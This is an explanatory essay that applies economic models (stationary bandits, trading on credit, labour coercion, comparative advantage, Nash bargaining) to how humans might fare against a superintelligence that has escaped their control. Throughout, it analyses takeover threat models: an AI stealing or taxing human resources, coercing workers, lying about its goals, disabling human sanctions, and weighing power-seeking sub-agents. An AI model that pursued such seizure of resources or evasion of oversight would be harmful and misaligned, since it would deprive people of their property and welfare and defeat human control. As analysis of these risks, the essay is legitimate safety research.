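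Grossman, however, finds in *Make us a king* that when predators are effective enough, a king who cares only about a ruling elite can make everyone, including the would-be predators, better off than having no king. The results differ because they depend on how well people can protect themselves without a ruler and how much the ruler can extract.

But anarchy is the wrong comparison for humans facing a superintelligence, because most people today live under governments and courts that protect at least some of their property. Feng's subjects had to choose between him and White Wolf. Even in Grossman's model, most people today would be worse off if a stationary bandit arrived.

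Historians might also object that dictators often don't behave like Olson's rancher. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether rulers such as Stalin and Mao resembled the profit-maximizers in Olson's theory. This objection is weaker against an AI that pursues paperclips as single-mindedly as the models assume, because it would have no ideology or personal grudges to distract it from revenue. An AI with the messier mix of goals that Yudkowsky expects training to produce might be as erratic as a human dictator.

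### Whether a long-lived AI would be patient

The result in both games depends on δ. Thompson expects it to be high because an AI can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. Olson likewise tied the behavior of human rulers to how long they expect to rule. A king who expects to rule for only another year gains by confiscating anything worth more than a year's tax on it, so his subjects have a selfish reason to wish him a long life.

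Even a potentially immortal AI has to expect to keep control of the humans if it is to tax them rather than steal. Suppose it has a δ of 0.99 but a 50% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival or a newer model. A unit of tax next year is then worth only 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495, to it now. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the AI steals. The exit game is especially prone to this problem, since the rivals that humans could leave for may also threaten the local AI's control of them.

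Fast growth has a similar effect. If an AI can triple its stock of machines every year, a unit of metal today is worth three next year, so the AI values a unit received next year at only a third of one received now. With δ at 1/3, taxing is worth 9 and stealing is worth 11. Because the AI is patient about paperclips in the distant future, it would want all the zinc at once. Only equally fast growth in human output would cancel this out. The AI would presumably run out of opportunities to grow this fast eventually, but by then it would already have taken everything.

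Patience also stops preventing theft if the AI can earn more from human land without the humans. If it could fill the land with robots and earn 7 a year, s_a would exceed the 6 it gets from taxing, and it would steal at any δ. Whether that happens depends on how long human work stays valuable.

How long an AI exists and how much it cares about the future are separate matters. An AI trained on hour-long tasks might give no weight to anything after the hour is up, even if copies of it last for centuries.

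### The case against short-sighted AIs

Some researchers want AIs to be short-sighted. Thompson cites Carlsmith and Thornley, who suggest that an AI concerned only with the near future would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. He warns that making AIs short-sighted may backfire, because an impatient AI that humans can't restrain takes everything at once.

Both sides can be right because they describe different stages. Saklakov's model covers the stage when humans can still shut the AI down. There, a patient AI may gain by attacking them, but one with a δ of 0.5 never does. The taxation game covers the stage after humans have lost control, when an AI with a δ of 0.9 taxes them and one with a δ of 0.4 steals from them. Short-sightedness therefore makes humans less likely to lose control, but worse off if they do.

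Which effect matters more depends on how an AI would escape human control. If escaping took years of planning, a short-sighted AI would seldom manage it, and Thompson's warning would rarely apply. If humans handed over control voluntarily, or if an AI became too strong to punish without trying to, its impatience would be dangerous. In these examples, an AI with a δ of exactly 0.5 would neither attack nor steal, but nobody knows the real payoffs well enough to aim for such a value.

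### An AI that can't trust its own agents

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans gives a different reason for restraint, which would stop an AI from becoming strong enough to take things at all. He starts from an economy in which the strong take whatever they like from the weak. A paperclip AI enters with no strength. If it could gain strength using few enough resources, it would rob the weakest person, use what it took to become stronger, rob the next weakest, and continue until it owned everything.

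Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialized goals. To become powerful, the paperclip AI would have to switch on an agent whose goal is to accumulate power. That agent would soon be stronger than its creator and take the creator's resources along with everyone else's, leaving no paperclips. The paperclip AI would thus face the same control problem that humans face with AI, and it would be intelligent enough to see this and leave the agent switched off. It would still create research agents, since those have no power to take anything from it. Gans concludes that such an AI would get all its resources through voluntary trade and couldn't make humans worse off.

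Gans rejects the obvious reply, that the AI could build an agent whose goal is to hand over whatever it acquires, because the agent could never be certain it had finished the job. It would keep accumulating power in case its creator needed more, and would resist being switched off. He says his paper can't settle a second reply, that an AI might improve itself directly while keeping its original goal, and accepts that the danger returns if this is possible. Thompson avoids the issue by assuming an AI strong enough to control any agents it creates.

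The argument also assumes that the creator is certain to lose everything. Suppose the paperclip AI makes 10 paperclips a year by trading, and would make 1,000 with the help of an obedient power-seeking agent. If the agent has a chance r of turning on it and leaving it with nothing, the AI creates the agent whenever 1,000(1 − r) is more than 10, or r is below 99%. A superintelligence could therefore take that gamble without having solved the control problem.

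If humans or another AI are likely to build a power-seeking agent, the paperclip AI could lose its 10 paperclips a year even if it doesn't build one itself. It would then accept an even smaller chance of keeping its own agent under control.

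## Without sanctions: refusing to produce until paid

An AI that taxes people leaves them something because it expects to collect again next year. In Thompson's last model, the AI gets only one chance to take zinc, perhaps because several AIs have a claim on the same miners and none can count on keeping them. Humans can't punish the AI or leave, but Thompson argues that they can still protect themselves because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has dug up.

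Humans now move first, producing either a large surplus of zinc or only enough for their own use. The AI sees their choice and then steals, trades or leaves them alone. If humans have no surplus, the AI can trade only by paying first and collecting the zinc later. The table gives Thompson's payoffs with new example numbers.

| Humans produce | The AI's choice | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surplus | Steals | S_a = 10 | −H_h = −8 |
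| A surplus | Trades | E_a = 5 | E_h = 5 |
| A surplus | Leaves them alone | I_a = 3 | I_h = 3 |
| Subsistence only | Steals | s_a = 1 | −h_h = −2 |
| Subsistence only | Leaves them alone | I_a = 3 | i_h = 1 |
| Subsistence only | Pays first, and humans deliver | δE_a = 5δ | E_h = 5 |
| Subsistence only | Pays first, and humans don't deliver | δs_a = δ | E_h − δh_h = 5 − 2δ |

If humans produce a surplus, the AI steals it, because 10 is more than it can get in any other way. If they produce only for subsistence, stealing brings it 1 and leaving them alone brings it 3. Paying in advance brings it 5, but only after a wait, so it values the deal at 5δ. It therefore pays if

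δE_a ≥ I_a, or δ ≥ I_a / E_a = 3/5 = 0.6.

If δ is 0.9, the AI values the deal at 4.5, so it pays and humans get 5. If δ is 0.5, it values the deal at 2.5, so it leaves humans alone and they get 1. Either result is better for humans than −8, so they never produce a surplus without payment.

The δ in this game covers the wait between payment and delivery, which may be much shorter than a year. An AI with a yearly δ of 0.4 would steal in the taxation game, but here it would pay for zinc due in six months, because its δ for half a year is about 0.63.

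Humans could also take the payment and produce nothing. The AI would then seize what little they had, leaving them with less than 5, so their promise to produce is believable partly because the AI is strong enough to punish them. These payoffs don't include the effort of digging the zinc. If humans value that effort at more than 2δ, they do better by breaking their promise.

The result also depends on a change in Thompson's assumptions. In the exit and taxation games, the AI got more by robbing people who had cut their production than by trading. Here he ranks robbing them last, because the AI has better uses for the energy and computing power a theft would require. If people living at subsistence still had things worth 6 to the AI, it would take those things, because buying is worth less than 5 to it.

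### Trading with armed caravans

Leeson built the original version of this model in *Trading with Bandits* (2007) to explain trade in late nineteenth-century west central Africa. Villagers around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers could supply ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Middlemen came in caravans of typically 70 or 80 people to buy these goods, and brought cloth, tobacco, gin, beads and guns. Some middlemen worked for European settlers on the Angolan coast and others worked for themselves.

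The caravans were often stronger than the villages. Villagers could get guns only from the middlemen, and most villages had no defences. No government had authority over both sides. Refusing to deal again with a violent caravan didn't protect villagers either, because they couldn't move away and the caravan could come back and rob them. In Leeson's model without credit, villagers therefore produce only for subsistence and caravans stay at home. Yet by the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying legal exports worth nearly $4 million a year through Angola alone.

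Leeson argues that villagers protected themselves by selling goods they had not yet gathered. They left the rubber in the forest and the elephants alive until a trader had paid, so a caravan that attacked earlier would find little to steal. They then delivered slowly, sometimes over years, which kept their stores small. The debt also gave the trader a reason to keep the villagers alive and healthy. If they didn't deliver, the trader could still use force. One trader, Hassani, seized ten men and ten goats from an indebted chief.

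The evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers. One of them, Paul Pogge, wrote that people had little inclination to gather goods unless they were paid in advance. Leeson also notes that references to credit are rare before the middle of the nineteenth century but common afterwards, when traders increasingly wanted ivory, rubber and wax. Angola banned slave trading in 1836 and slavery in 1858. Credit gave little protection against caravans that wanted slaves, because villagers could not leave people uncollected in the forest as they could goods.

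These reports show that credit was common, but they are weaker evidence of why it was common. Hunters may have needed advances to support themselves on long trips, whether or not anyone threatened to rob them. Most of Leeson's travellers visited in the second half of the century, so the absence of earlier reports of credit may partly reflect a lack of witnesses.

Some villages held their wealth in livestock and slaves, which they couldn't keep out of reach. Leeson argues that they made up for this by charging caravans tribute before allowing trade. Suppose a caravan could get 4 by robbing such a village and 5 by trading on credit. It would trade only if its δ was at least 0.8. A caravan with a δ of 0.9 would value trade at 4.5, so it would pay up to 0.5 in tribute. These payments helped the village cover its losses to less patient caravans, which robbed it.

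Humans facing a superintelligence would be more like these villages. They can leave zinc in the ground, but they can't hide their land, buildings or power stations. If Yudkowsky is right that the AI would value people's land and sunlight more than their work, people would have a great deal for it to steal even if they produced only enough to live on.

### Whether the deal would hold

The AI might collect the zinc and then take its payment back, a move that Thompson's game doesn't include. Leeson's villagers reduced this risk by asking for things they would soon use up, such as alcohol, tobacco and cloth. Humans could ask the AI for food, electricity or medical treatment. Knowledge might be an even safer payment, since the AI could not easily make everyone forget how to cure a disease. A solar farm would be a poor choice, because it would add to what the AI could steal.

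Another AI might take the zinc before the one that paid for it arrives. If the buyer has a chance k of collecting, it pays only if δk is at least 0.6. With a δ of 0.9, k has to be at least two-thirds. Leeson doubts that caravans could often steal goods owed to others, because they would have had to know when villagers had gathered the goods and arrive before the creditor. A superintelligence could probably find out when the goods were ready. Thompson gives the AI only one chance because its hold on the miners is weak, and that weak hold therefore also makes it riskier to pay them in advance.

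The model still applies if the AI can make the zinc itself. That ability raises I_a, the AI's payoff from leaving humans alone. If I_a rose from 3 to 4.8, the AI would pay in advance only if its δ was at least 0.96.

But the model assumes that humans withhold their work together. Mohseni shows that identical groups of suppliers would undercut one another until each got only its disagreement payoff, which is 1 in this example.

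A single buyer could push the price almost as low. Leeson expects a caravan with no competitors would have paid barely more than subsistence. Competition seems to have helped some villagers, since one traveller complained that they already had plenty of cloth and charged more than he could afford.

### Forcing people to work

If the AI finds no zinc to steal, it could force people to dig some, an option Thompson's game leaves out. Suppose force costs the AI K now and brings it the surplus, worth 10, after the same wait as a purchase. Force is then worth 10δ − K to the AI and paying in advance is worth 5δ, so it prefers force if K is less than 5δ, which is 4.5 when δ is 0.9.

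On slavery, he replies that a "rational slave-owner" would look after productive workers, but this concerns only how the AI would treat people it had already forced to work. He thereby accepts that their refusal would not have stopped the AI. His reply also relies on the AI's interest in their future output, which the credit game removes at the start.

Further north, companies later forced villagers to collect wild rubber, one of the goods that Leeson's villagers had left in the forest. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, by Lowes and Montero, describes two companies that did this from 1892 to 1906 in the Congo Free State, the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. The companies counted the men in each village and demanded about four kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one area, collecting this much took about 10 days out of every 14. Armed sentries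 imprisoned, whipped or killed people who fell short and held their relatives hostage, so villagers who left rubber in the forest couldn't protect their families.

The companies made huge profits this way, but they needed a permanent force. They assigned 25 to 80 riflemen to each new collection post and another 65 to 100 sentries to the villages around it. A passing caravan could not have supervised months of work like this, but a superintelligence with enough machines presumably could.

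The Congo also gives little reason to expect a slave-owner to show restraint. The rubber companies' original contracts gave them rights for 30 and 50 years, yet by 1905 they had almost exhausted the rubber. Villagers had no time to tend their fields, and many went hungry. By one estimate, 10 million people, about half the population of the whole Congo, died between 1880 and 1920. The companies' European agents earned more by collecting more rubber, so they had little reason to protect the companies' long-term interests. A single AI might avoid this conflict of interest, but if it had only one chance to take resources, it would have no long-term interest to protect.

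#### What makes force worthwhile

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can use guards, weapons or other threats to make refusing a job more painful. Suppose a worker's outside option, meaning what they could get elsewhere, is worth 4, and the employer can reduce the value of refusing by 2. The worker will then accept any job worth at least 2.

In the credit game, Thompson fixes the humans' payoff from being left alone at i_h. An AI that could burn their food stores or take hostages could push the payoff from refusing to work far below i_h, and the humans might then dig zinc for almost nothing.

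In the coercion model, the employer can't observe effort directly, so it pays workers when they succeed. Threats let it pay less for each success, which saves more money when workers succeed often. If the employer has to spend 0.2g² on a threat that makes refusal worse for the worker by g, it chooses a g of 2 for a worker who succeeds 80% of the time and a g of 1 for one who succeeds 40% of the time. Employers who want more effort therefore use more coercion. When coercion is less expensive, people work harder and end up worse off, which is a bad sign if a superintelligence can threaten people using few resources.

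A better outside option forces the employer to offer workers more. The employer therefore settles for less effort, and so gains less by threatening them. Suppose the outside option improves from 4 to 5 and the employer responds by reducing g from 2 to 1.5. The worker's payoff rises by 1.5, from 2 to 3.5, even though the outside option improved by only 1. This suggests that humans should try to become better able to live without the AI.

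But the ability to live independently can give rulers a reason to take people's freedom away. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argues that when good land is plentiful, landowners can live off other people's work only if the government stops those people from leaving. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the wage can start a farm. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In between, conquests opened up new land, and the state needed to support a large class of soldiers.

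Domar admits that free land alone doesn't produce serfdom. England did not bring serfdom back after the Black Death, although workers had become scarce. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain why scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. It makes each worker's output more valuable, which encourages coercion, but it can also raise what workers could earn elsewhere, for instance in cities, which discourages it. Humans who had nowhere to escape from an AI would benefit little from the second effect.

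Better outside options reduce coercion in this model only because effort is hard to observe. If the employer could observe and dictate people's effort, it would use the same amount of force whatever their outside options were. A superintelligence might be able to watch miners that closely. Force seems less suited to work that depends on care or skill. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued that slavery was common in tasks that needed effort but rare in those that needed care. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that coerced workers have a reason to avoid learning skills that would make them more useful to their employer, since the employer would then coerce them more. If a superintelligence wanted skilled work from people, they could therefore bargain better by withholding that work than by withholding zinc.

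## How long AI will need human work

An AI that taxes people, or pays them in advance, spares them because it wants what they will produce. Both restraints disappear when it can get the same things more cheaply without human work. Suppose humans charge 5 for zinc that robots could dig for 6. If humans refuse to dig, the AI has to pay 1 more. If robots could dig the zinc for 4, the refusal would cost the AI nothing, and the miners would only be occupying land it could use.

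### Comparative advantage

An AI could be better than people at every task and still gain by leaving some tasks to them. Economists explain this with comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do that task than others would, even if others do it better.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies the idea to computing power. In his example, a gigaflop can produce $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering per hour, while a human doctor produces $200 worth of care. To complete the example, suppose the doctor could produce only $50 worth of engineering per hour.

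| Who does what | Care | Engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI treats patients and the human does engineering | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| The AI does engineering and the human treats patients | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |

The AI is five times better at medicine, but each hour it spends on patients means giving up $2,000 worth of engineering. Smith thinks cheaper chips won't change this, because computing power will always be limited and a richer economy will have more valuable uses for it. The value lost by diverting it to lesser tasks will therefore keep rising, in his view.

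Even so, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle doesn't predict how high wages will be or who will receive the gains.

Smith makes an exception for energy. A shortage of chips protects human workers because people don't run on chips, but people and AI both need energy. Suppose the doctor earns $200 a day and needs 10 units of energy a day for food, heating and everything else. At $10 a unit, this costs $100. If an AI can turn each unit into $30 worth of engineering, its owners will pay up to $30 for it, and the doctor's needs could then cost $300. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in medicine but couldn't survive on $200 a day.

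Smith doubts this will happen, partly because chip production depends on much more than energy. The cost of a chip plant has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. He also expects governments to stop AI from starving people. When he republished the essay on his blog Noahpinion in 2026, he emphasised this danger more and called for laws to keep data centres from using too much land and energy.

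Those laws would work only if a government could punish the AI or its owners. Smith also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and lists an AI that owns its own means of production as a separate worry. A superintelligence that could take energy freely wouldn't have to outbid the doctor.

### Wages when machines can do every job

*We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models an economy in which computers can do any job if they have enough computing power. Human work is worth the computing power it saves. In Smith's example, replacing the doctor for an hour would take a fifth of a gigaflop, which would otherwise produce $400 worth of engineering. The doctor's hourly pay could therefore rise to $400 if patients came to value care more, but above that an AI would take over.

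Smith expects this ceiling to keep rising as AI finds better uses for its time. In Restrepo's model, the ceiling eventually stops rising because extra computing power expands all the essential kinds of work together, and each unit adds as much output as the one before. Wages then stop growing even though output continues to grow.

Restrepo also explains why people wouldn't keep essential work permanently. If machines built all the power plants and humans did all the repairs, a tenfold increase in plants with the same number of repairers would eventually leave most plants idle. The economy can keep growing only if machines do repairs too. People might keep work that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, but only at wages too low to make automation worthwhile.

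Once machines can do everything essential, total output is the sum of what people and machines produce. If machines produce nine times as much as people do, a strike by all of humanity would reduce the AI's output by about 10%. Mohseni writes this dependence as 1 − θ. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Ten billion human brains, at a high estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second each, would supply one part in 10²⁶ of that.

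Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for other scarce resources. He expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy, and notes that people would also earn more from the land they own. But an AI that can seize land has no reason to pay its owners or leave the zone alone.

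Wages could fall before machines can do every job. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume machines take over those that need the least first. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. In an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as the share rises to 91%. At that point labour is no longer scarcer than capital, and a unit of each earns the same.

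Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages might change over time.

| Scenario | Wages |
|---|---|
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Rapid automation, but some tasks always need humans | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| Slow, steady automation that never finishes | Keep rising |
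| The same slow automation, with a fixed supply of minerals or land | Peak after about 10 years, with labour no longer scarce after 25 |

These dates depend on the values Korinek and Suh chose, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. In the last row, a shared need for something scarce eventually lowers wages even though some tasks still need humans, which supports Smith's exception. Korinek and Suh add that a society could keep wages up by reserving jobs such as priest and judge for people, but an AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to do so.

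An AI could still need people even when wages are low. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, every task is essential, so output falls to zero if nobody does the tasks that machines can't. After wages have collapsed but before automation is complete, the AI would lose little output if one worker left but all of it if everyone did. People would therefore have great leverage only if they acted together.

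### What happened to working horses

Mohseni uses American horses to show what can happen to a weaker partner when the stronger one no longer needs its work. The United States had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915, 13.9 million in 1940 and 3.1 million in 1960 (Kilby, 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*).

Horses needed land that people could use for something else. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that a farm horse ate the output of about three acres of cropland a year. Feeding all American horses and mules took 93 million acres in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. If a farmer could earn $50 a year by selling crops from the three acres, and the horse's work was worth $60, the farmer would keep the horse. If a tractor reduced the value of that work to $40, the farmer would do better without the horse, even though the horse could pull a plough as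 well as ever.

The comparison between horses and humans is weak because people, unlike horses, can own property, organize strikes, vote, fight back and decide how many children to have. These differences matter a great deal today, but they would matter much less if a superintelligence could ignore property rights and defeat any resistance.

Tractors and cars could also do nearly everything that working horses did. *You are not a horse* objects that the argument for human obsolescence relies almost entirely on assuming AI will be a perfect substitute for human labour. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, adds that people can use new technology to become more productive, which horses couldn't. He also expects people to own the AIs and spend the profits on things other people make. This assumes the AI hasn't taken control of the profits.

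Horse numbers later recovered. Kilby reports an industry estimate of 9.2 million in 2003, by which time most horses were kept for companionship or recreation. They recovered because people like horses, and an AI that gave no weight to human welfare would have no similar reason to keep people.

### When AI could survive without people

The economic models do not establish when machines will be able to do all the necessary work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposes a test of AI self-sufficiency in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An AI population passes if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots already in place to run the mines, chip plants and power stations. An AI that knew how to maintain a power grid might still shut down if humans had been doing the maintenance.

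Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the timing in a 2026 conversation published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

#### Robots

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, so better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing.

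He also expects manufacturing to take a long time. Six years before the debate, he saw a company's delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

The timing depends heavily on how fast robot production grows. If manufacturers made 10,000 suitable robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made 100 million in total by the fourteenth year. If they tripled production every year, they would reach that total in the tenth. Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore depends on very fast growth, far fewer humanoids or another technology. She suggests that a superintelligence might invent tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria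 do. Lee thinks a technology that different could take decades to develop.

Repairs set another limit. Lee worries about robots that go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out, whereas a human body can work for decades. If each hour of robot work requires half an hour of repairs by other robots, robots can spend only half their time running mines and factories. If it requires an hour or more, repairs take up all their time, however many robots there are.

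#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. He argues that thousands of workers know things about particular machines that no manual contains.

Cotra replies that companies can profit by training AI to do this work, so AIs may learn much of it while the workers are still there. More capable AIs might work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Lee is less sure that automation would make chip plants much more profitable, since he expects they have already automated most routine tasks.

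The research group AI Impacts argues that these gaps give an AI with long-term goals a strong reason not to kill everyone too early. It estimates that the processors AI runs on last about five to seven years. If restarting production took 20 years, the AI would run out of working processors first, unless it had stockpiled enough. The AI could practise making chips before it attacked, but people would probably notice an AI running its own chip plant more easily than one lying about its goals.

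#### A small workforce under AI direction

An AI could stop needing most people long before it stopped needing everyone. Cotra describes people wearing cameras and earpieces who do physical work while an AI tells them what to do. They wouldn't need specialist knowledge, because the AI would have it. She thinks a thousand people, or a few thousand, working alongside millions of robots might eventually be enough.

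Lee agrees that AI could run a society in this way at least a decade before robots could replace people completely, if people cooperated. But he thinks the AI would need tens of millions of people. Even if robots did 99% of the work in a Chilean mine, somebody would have to be in Chile to do the rest, and the same would go for thousands of other mines, forests and cable networks. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the AI systems that exist today.

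Even if an AI needed 40 million workers, they would be only about 0.5% of humanity, and its need for their work would not protect anyone else. Cotra warns that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get enough workers by coercing a few people or recruiting willing ones.

She therefore thinks an AI could take over and keep control while it still depended on humans. Her ten-year forecast and Lee's 50-year one are both for when an AI would no longer need even one person, and most people could lose their leverage much earlier.

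### Who benefits from being needed

An AI may pay very little even for an input it can't do without. Under Mohseni's Proposition 8, identical suppliers undercut one another down to their disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on what they supply.

Suppose three regions can each supply something worth 1,000 to the AI, which needs only one of them. Each region had 60 before the AI arrived and would get 40 without a deal. If one region asks for 500, another gains by asking for 400, and they keep undercutting each other until they ask for only 40. If the regions would instead get 40, 45 and 50 without a deal, the first region can win by asking for just under 45. All three still end up with less than the 60 they had before.

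The regions could do much better by selling as one group. But if they agreed to ask for 900 and split it equally, each would get 300, and any one region could gain by secretly offering to be the AI's only supplier for 800. The same temptation would weaken a strike by all the workers machines couldn't yet replace.

A supplier that the AI can't replace is in a much stronger position. Mohseni gives the example of a small elite, 5% of the population, that controls computing and its supply chain. Even if the AI gives human welfare no weight, the elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI's independence θ passes 0.92. For everyone else to stay above the baseline, the AI has to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9.

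Much of this gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest of the population has less bargaining power than the elite and loses more if bargaining fails. With the elite's values for both, the rest of the population needs no help from the AI's goals at a θ of 0.5. Proposition 8 offers some support for the bargaining power assumption, since ordinary people are easier to replace than the owners of a unique chip plant.

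Governments that control chips and data centres could therefore have leverage over an AI without that leverage benefiting their citizens. Mohseni notes that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. A government funded by payments from an AI might similarly have little reason to share the money with its citizens.

Control of chips might not last either. Cotra describes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the bottleneck in making AI chips, but its customers have a strong incentive to expand production. Korinek and Suh suggest that computing power may earn very high returns at first and then, once there is enough of it, become an ordinary kind of capital. They expect land, minerals and energy to stay scarce for longer, but a superintelligence that humans can't punish could take those. The unwritten knowledge of chip engineers would be harder to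 seize, although companies have good commercial reasons to train AI to replace it.

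## How much human welfare falls when sanctions are lost

Once an AI can do without human work, people's only remaining leverage is their ability to harm it. Thompson's four games seem to show how much worse off people would be without that leverage, because only the first game includes credible sanctions. He says humans fare worse in each successive game. The table lists their payoffs, using the numbers from the earlier example and assuming that a tax reduces their payoffs as much as skimming does.

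| What protects humans | Their payoff if it works | Their payoff if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Credible sanctions | E_h = 5 | −H_h = −8 |
| Leaving for a rival AI | −h_h = −4 a year | −H_h = −8 once, then −f_h = −5 a year |
| The AI's interest in taxing them again | −h_h = −4 a year | −H_h = −8 a year |
| Refusing to produce until paid | E_h = 5 | i_h = 1 |

Sanctions work if punishing the AI costs humans less than the theft does. The other three protections work if the AI is patient enough.

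The first three rows fit Thompson's ranking. Trade is worth 5 a year to humans and skimming −4, so they lose 9 a year if they can no longer threaten to punish, only to leave. A single AI that taxes them leaves them no worse off than skimming does, unless it is impatient. The last row doesn't fit, because Thompson calls it his bleakest scenario, yet humans can end up trading for the same 5 as in the first game. Even if the AI is too impatient to pay in advance, they get 1, which is better than being skimmed or taxed.

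This happens because Thompson sets the payoffs afresh for each game, and players compare payoffs only within a game. Subtracting 10 from every human payoff in the last game would change nobody's choices, but humans would then end up with −5 or −9, making that game the bleakest. Thompson therefore asserts that part of his ranking without deriving it. A model can measure how far welfare falls only if it uses a standard that stays the same when sanctions disappear.

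### Measuring from a fixed baseline

Mohseni measures every outcome against the welfare humans had before the AI. In his model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials they could use. A share of x gives humans a payoff of

u_H = 1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises with x, but each extra piece of land or energy adds less than the one before. Before the AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so the pre-AI baseline is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632.

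The AI's technology raises s, so humans can reach the baseline with fewer resources. If s is 4, the share they need, x_h, is only 0.25, because 4 × 0.25 = 1.

The AI makes κ units of whatever it wants from each unit of resources, so κ measures its capability. Keeping human labour, institutions and infrastructure running takes some minimum share of resources. If humans get a share x that meets this minimum, the AI's output is κ(1 − x). If x is below the minimum, the AI produces only a fraction θ of that amount, where θ measures its independence from humans.

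When bargaining fails, humans lose the fraction λ of their baseline and are left with 0.632 × (1 − λ). The AI produces what it could make alone with all the resources, κθ, minus the damage humans do to it, γκ. An AI that gives human welfare no weight therefore accepts a human share of x only if

κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − γ), or x < (1 − θ) + γ.

This gives Mohseni's Proposition 1. An uncaring AI can accept a deal that leaves humans above their baseline only if

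x_h < (1 − θ) + γ.

The right-hand side adds the AI's dependence on humans to the damage humans can do to it. Suppose humans need a share of 25%, the AI would lose 15% of its output without their help, and they could destroy another 15%. Neither source of leverage would be enough alone, but together they come to 30%, so a good deal is possible. If better robots cut the AI's dependence to 5%, the total falls to 20% and a good deal is no longer possible.

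Capability cancels out of the condition but still affects it through γ, the fraction of the AI's potential output that humans can destroy. Humans who can destroy 5 units of output have a γ of 0.5 against an AI with a capability of 10, but only 0.005 against one with a capability of 1,000. Some sanctions don't weaken as capability grows. A switch that turns off half of an AI's machines destroys half its output however good the machines are, and it weakens only when the AI moves to machines the switch doesn't reach.

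The model assumes that humans inflict the damage when bargaining fails, and leaves out Thompson's question of whether they would still want to. A threat that isn't credible therefore adds nothing to γ.

An AI that depends on people benefits from their existence, but one that is restrained only by their sanctions would be better off if they disappeared. Mohseni therefore doesn't count a peace that rests on sanctions alone as mutually beneficial, even if humans live well under it. Such an AI would also have a constant reason to disable the sanctions.

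### A good deal that humans may not get

Proposition 1 says when the AI could accept a deal that leaves humans above their baseline. Which deal the two sides reach depends on their bargaining power. In Mohseni's version of Nash's theory, they settle on the share that maximizes

(u_H − d_H)^(1−p) × (u_A − d_A)^p,

where u_A is the AI's payoff and d_H and d_A are the two disagreement points. The AI's bargaining power p runs from 0 to 1 and stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer. At p = 0.5 the two sides have equal power.

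In Proposition 2, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives humans just enough to keep them working or just enough to stop them walking away, whichever is more. Suppose the AI can produce nothing without humans, s is 4, λ is 0.5, and keeping people working takes 5% of resources. That 5% would give humans a payoff of 0.18, but walking away would give them 0.316, so the AI gives them 0.316. They end up with half of what they had before the AI, even though it can produce nothing without them.

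Mohseni also traces a path along which capability, independence, bargaining power and λ all rise together. Humans fall below their baseline when the AI's independence is about 0.34, because by then the AI bargains too well, although they could in principle stay above it until independence reached two-thirds. At 0.34, the AI would still lose about two-thirds of its output without humans.

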